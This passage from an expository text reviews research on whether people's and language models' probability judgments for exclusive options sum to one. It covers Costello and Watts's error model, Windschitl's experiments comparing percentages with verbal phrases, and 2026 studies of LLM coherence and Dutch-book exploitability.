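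The formula also doesn't account for the total amount of evidence. Two options with support of 1 each get probabilities of 0.5 each, and so do two options with support of 10 each.

### Errors that cancel out

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people follow the laws of probability but make random errors. In their model, someone estimates the probability of rain by recalling past days and counting the rainy ones. For each day there is a small chance d that they misremember, and this chance is the same for rainy and dry days. If the true share of rainy days is p, their average estimate is

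p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = p + d − 2dp.

With d = 0.1, a true share of 0.7 becomes 0.66 on average, and a true share of 0.3 becomes 0.34. The errors move both averages towards one half by the same amount, so they still sum to one. For n exclusive options that cover every case, the average total is 1 + (n − 2)d. With d = 0.1, that is 1.1 for three options and 1.2 for four.

A single assumption thus produces both patterns. According to Costello and Watts, Tversky and Koehler needed a separate assumption to explain why estimates for a claim and its negation total one. But the errors cancel only on average, so one person's two estimates may total 0.9 on one occasion and 1.1 on another. They also cancel only if both kinds of error are equally common. If people overlooked 15% of the days on which a claim was true and wrongly counted 5% of the other days, the two estimates would total 0.9 on average.

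Both theories predict that the total for a pair will stay near one whether the evidence for the two options is strong or weak.

### Percentages and words

Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability…*, suspected that people's probabilities for two complementary options sum to one because they are asked for percentages. People know that if one option gets 30%, the other must get 70%, so they divide 100 points between the two. If they weren't asked for percentages, they might judge each option mostly on its own evidence.

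To test this, Windschitl gave 440 students four short scenarios. In one, two politicians were the only remaining candidates for an award. Some students read the weak version, in which the award was for "Republican of the Year" and neither candidate fitted it well. Powerful older Republicans disliked one, and the other had tried to keep abortion legal. Others read the strong version, in which the award was for "Democrat of the Year" and both candidates seemed likely to win.

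Half the students answered in percentages, and the others chose from eleven phrases ranging from "impossible" to "certain". Windschitl scored every answer from 0 to 10 and added up each student's scores for each scenario, so a total of 10 on the percentage scale means 100%. The table gives the average totals.

| Scenario | Options | Percentages, weak evidence | Percentages, strong evidence | Words, weak evidence | Words, strong evidence |
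|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 2 | 9.9 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 12.4 |
| Lawyer or engineer | 2 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| Senate race | 3 | 11.5 | 12.6 | 16.9 | 19.2 |
| Suspects | 4 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 19.4 | 21.5 |

In the politician scenario, stronger evidence raised the verbal total by 2.1 but the percentage total by only 0.6. The smaller rise was still statistically significant, so using percentages did not eliminate the effect. The lawyer and engineer scenario supports Windschitl less well, because the totals rose by similar amounts on both scales. In a follow-up with 151 people and two suspects, the verbal total rose from 10.2 to 12.0.

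Two beliefs with a verbal total of 10 may not sum to one, because the phrases may not be evenly spaced. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that the numbers people attach to opposite words such as "likely" and "unlikely" do not add up exactly to the full scale. Windschitl accepts this limit and relies on the change between the weak and strong versions. But each student read only one version of a scenario, so the totals do not show that any one person would break the falling claim.

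### Sally and Pat

In Windschitl's second experiment, 372 students compared two claims directly. They imagined drawing one description from a box of descriptions of only politicians and journalists, and another from a box of descriptions of only teachers and librarians. Sally, from the first box, had a degree in communication studies, had worked in public relations and showed leadership qualities, which fits both a politician and a journalist. Pat, from the second, was a rock climber and bass player who had broken off two engagements, which suggests neither a teacher nor a librarian.

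Half the students chose between a $5 bet that Sally was a politician and one that Pat was a teacher. The other half chose between a bet that Sally was a journalist and one that Pat was a librarian. Under the falling claim, anyone who is more confident that Sally is a politician than that Pat is a teacher must be less confident that Sally is a journalist than that Pat is a librarian. If people bet on what they are more confident of, and ties are rare, the percentage of the first group who bet on Sally and the percentage of the second group who did so should therefore add up to about 100%.

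| Students | Sally a politician, over Pat a teacher | Sally a journalist, over Pat a librarian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet before stating probabilities | 61.3% | 79.6% | 140.9% |
| Stated probabilities first | 47.3% | 67.7% | 115.0% |
| Bet first, and later stated pairs that total exactly 100% | 54.8% | 72.9% | 127.7% |
| Stated probabilities first, in pairs that total exactly 100% | 44.7% | 56.3% | 101.0% |

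The third row matters most. These students understood percentages and later gave pairs that obeyed the complement rule, but as a group their earlier bets did not fit the rule. When similar students stated their percentages first, the preference for Sally disappeared.

Windschitl concludes that the percentages do not reflect the beliefs behind ordinary choices, and that stating them can change those beliefs. This seems right as psychology, though there could be another explanation for the bets. Someone who gave each profession a probability of one half would have no reason to prefer either person, and might choose Sally because they felt they knew more about her, much as many people avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn. A defender of the rule can also welcome the effect of stating percentages first, because doing so may have made students consider the evidence for the other profession, which they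 should have done anyway.

Not all of the percentages obeyed the rule. Among students who bet first, the average percentages for Sally's two professions totalled 99.7, but those for Pat's totalled only 85.0. Some students may not have realised that Pat had to be one or the other. If they did realise this, their low confidence in both professions is what Shafer would expect from people with little evidence for either.

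### When does evidence for one option count against the other?

In 1998 Craig McKenzie found larger departures from the rule even with numerical probabilities, as Windschitl describes. McKenzie taught people the symptoms of two invented diseases, zimosis and puneria. Some learned to tell the diseases apart, so that each symptom pointed to one or the other. Others learned separately which symptoms indicated each disease. McKenzie then described patients who had exactly one of the two diseases, and asked for the probability of one disease and later of the other.

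People who had learned to tell the diseases apart gave probabilities that totalled about one. Those who had learned about each disease separately tended to give totals above one when a patient's symptoms fitted both diseases, and below one when they fitted neither. In this case, whether people followed the rule depended on how they had learned about the evidence, not only on the number scale.

This helps to explain a result that seems to contradict Windschitl's. In 1993 Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and Rami Zwick asked people about 300 items of general knowledge, each in two opposite forms. For example, one item was that the Monroe Doctrine came before the founding of the Republican Party, and its opposite was that it came after. Answers in words and in numbers both came very close to obeying the rule. Windschitl replies that anything a person remembers in favour of one order of events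 is directly a reason against the other, whereas evidence that a politician raised a lot of money counts against her rival only because one of the two must win.

Smets's cough is more like the politicians, since a cough brings lung cancer to mind and does not seem to be about the absence of cancer. The experiments suggest that his reaction is common, but they do not show that it is correct, because people who react this way neglect evidence they have, namely that exactly one option is true.

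Totals can also fall below one for other reasons. Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz reported in 1999 that this happens with hard factual questions, where people know little in favour of either answer. Lyle Brenner and Yuval Rottenstreich proposed that people interpret an option more strictly when judging its probability than when it is the alternative. For example, someone may count fewer graduates as salespeople when judging how likely a graduate is to be a salesperson rather than a social worker, and fewer as social workers when judging the reverse.

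Before the 2020 US presidential election, Huang and colleagues asked 1,451 Americans for 78 probabilities each, on a slider from 0 to 100. The answers broke the rule even though the questions about whether Joe Biden would win a state and whether Donald Trump would win it came in the same block. Nobody saw a claim and its explicit negation side by side, which may be why the scale did not prompt people to make their answers add up to 100.

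### Language models

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) put the same election questions to OpenAI's language model GPT-5. They asked it to answer as 553 people who matched Huang's participants in age, gender, education and region. GPT-5 obeyed the complement rule almost perfectly but made other errors, such as giving "A and B" a higher probability than one of the two claims alone.

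Other models do worse, and the result depends on how researchers obtain the probability. They can ask a model to write a number, or they can measure the probability it assigns to "yes" as the next word of its answer. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared both methods for Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model, and also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For example, one sentence may entail another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked in separate requests whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of answers.

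| Model and method | Average distance of the total from one | Average total | Pairs with both answers above 0.5 | Pairs with both answers below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.054 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, next word | 0.293 | 0.736 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, written number | 0.122 | 1.054 | 47 | 10 |

The two methods show opposite errors for Qwen, so it is unclear which numbers, if either, we should call its credences. Windschitl found a similar problem with words and percentages.

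Jev's answers to three separate questions about the labels of an item totalled 1.14 on average, which resembles the human pattern. It gave an average of 0.380 for "the label is X" and 0.624 for "the label is either Y or Z". With d = 0.14, Costello and Watts's formula gives almost exactly these averages and the total of 1.14. But Jev's average for "the label is not X" was 0.674, whereas the formula gives 0.62. Random error is also unlikely to be the cause, because Jev's answers barely changed when Li and colleagues repeated the questions.

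In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured violations of the laws of probability by the profit that a bettor could guarantee. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related claims about a stock's return on the next trading day, each in a separate session, and treated the answers as prices for bets. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked. For a single pair of credences x and y, the guaranteed profit is half the difference between x + y and one, so the worst model was about as exploitable as someone with credence 0.7 in both a claim and its negation. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, came closer to obeying the laws of probability when asked about a claim and its negation together, and closer still when asked about all 14 claims at once. An irrelevant remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% increased its violations.

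Language models can state probabilities that sum to one and still break other rules of probability. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) found that seven recent models nearly always gave exhaustive options probabilities that summed to one, with a typical gap of at most 0.02, but several failed a test that combines additivity with the product rule. Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory will close, and we do not know whether the newspaper is careful. The probability of closure should equal the probability that the newspaper is careful times the probability of closure if it is, plus the corresponding product for a careless newspaper. For the weakest model, the two sides of this equation differed by an average of 0.37 in log-odds, or about 9 percentage points near a probability of one half.

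Credences can also obey the rule and be uninformative. Li and colleagues note that a system could answer 1/3 whenever they ask whether a label applies and 2/3 whenever they ask whether it does not. It would pass all their tests without reading the item. Someone with credence 0.9 in a true claim and 0.2 in its negation breaks the rule, but has a Brier score of 0.05, far better than the 0.5 of someone who obeys it by always answering one half.

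Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained models to avoid sure losses. When the training did not reward matching the facts, half of the runs ended in uninformative answers. Adding that reward prevented this without making the models less accurate on the task.
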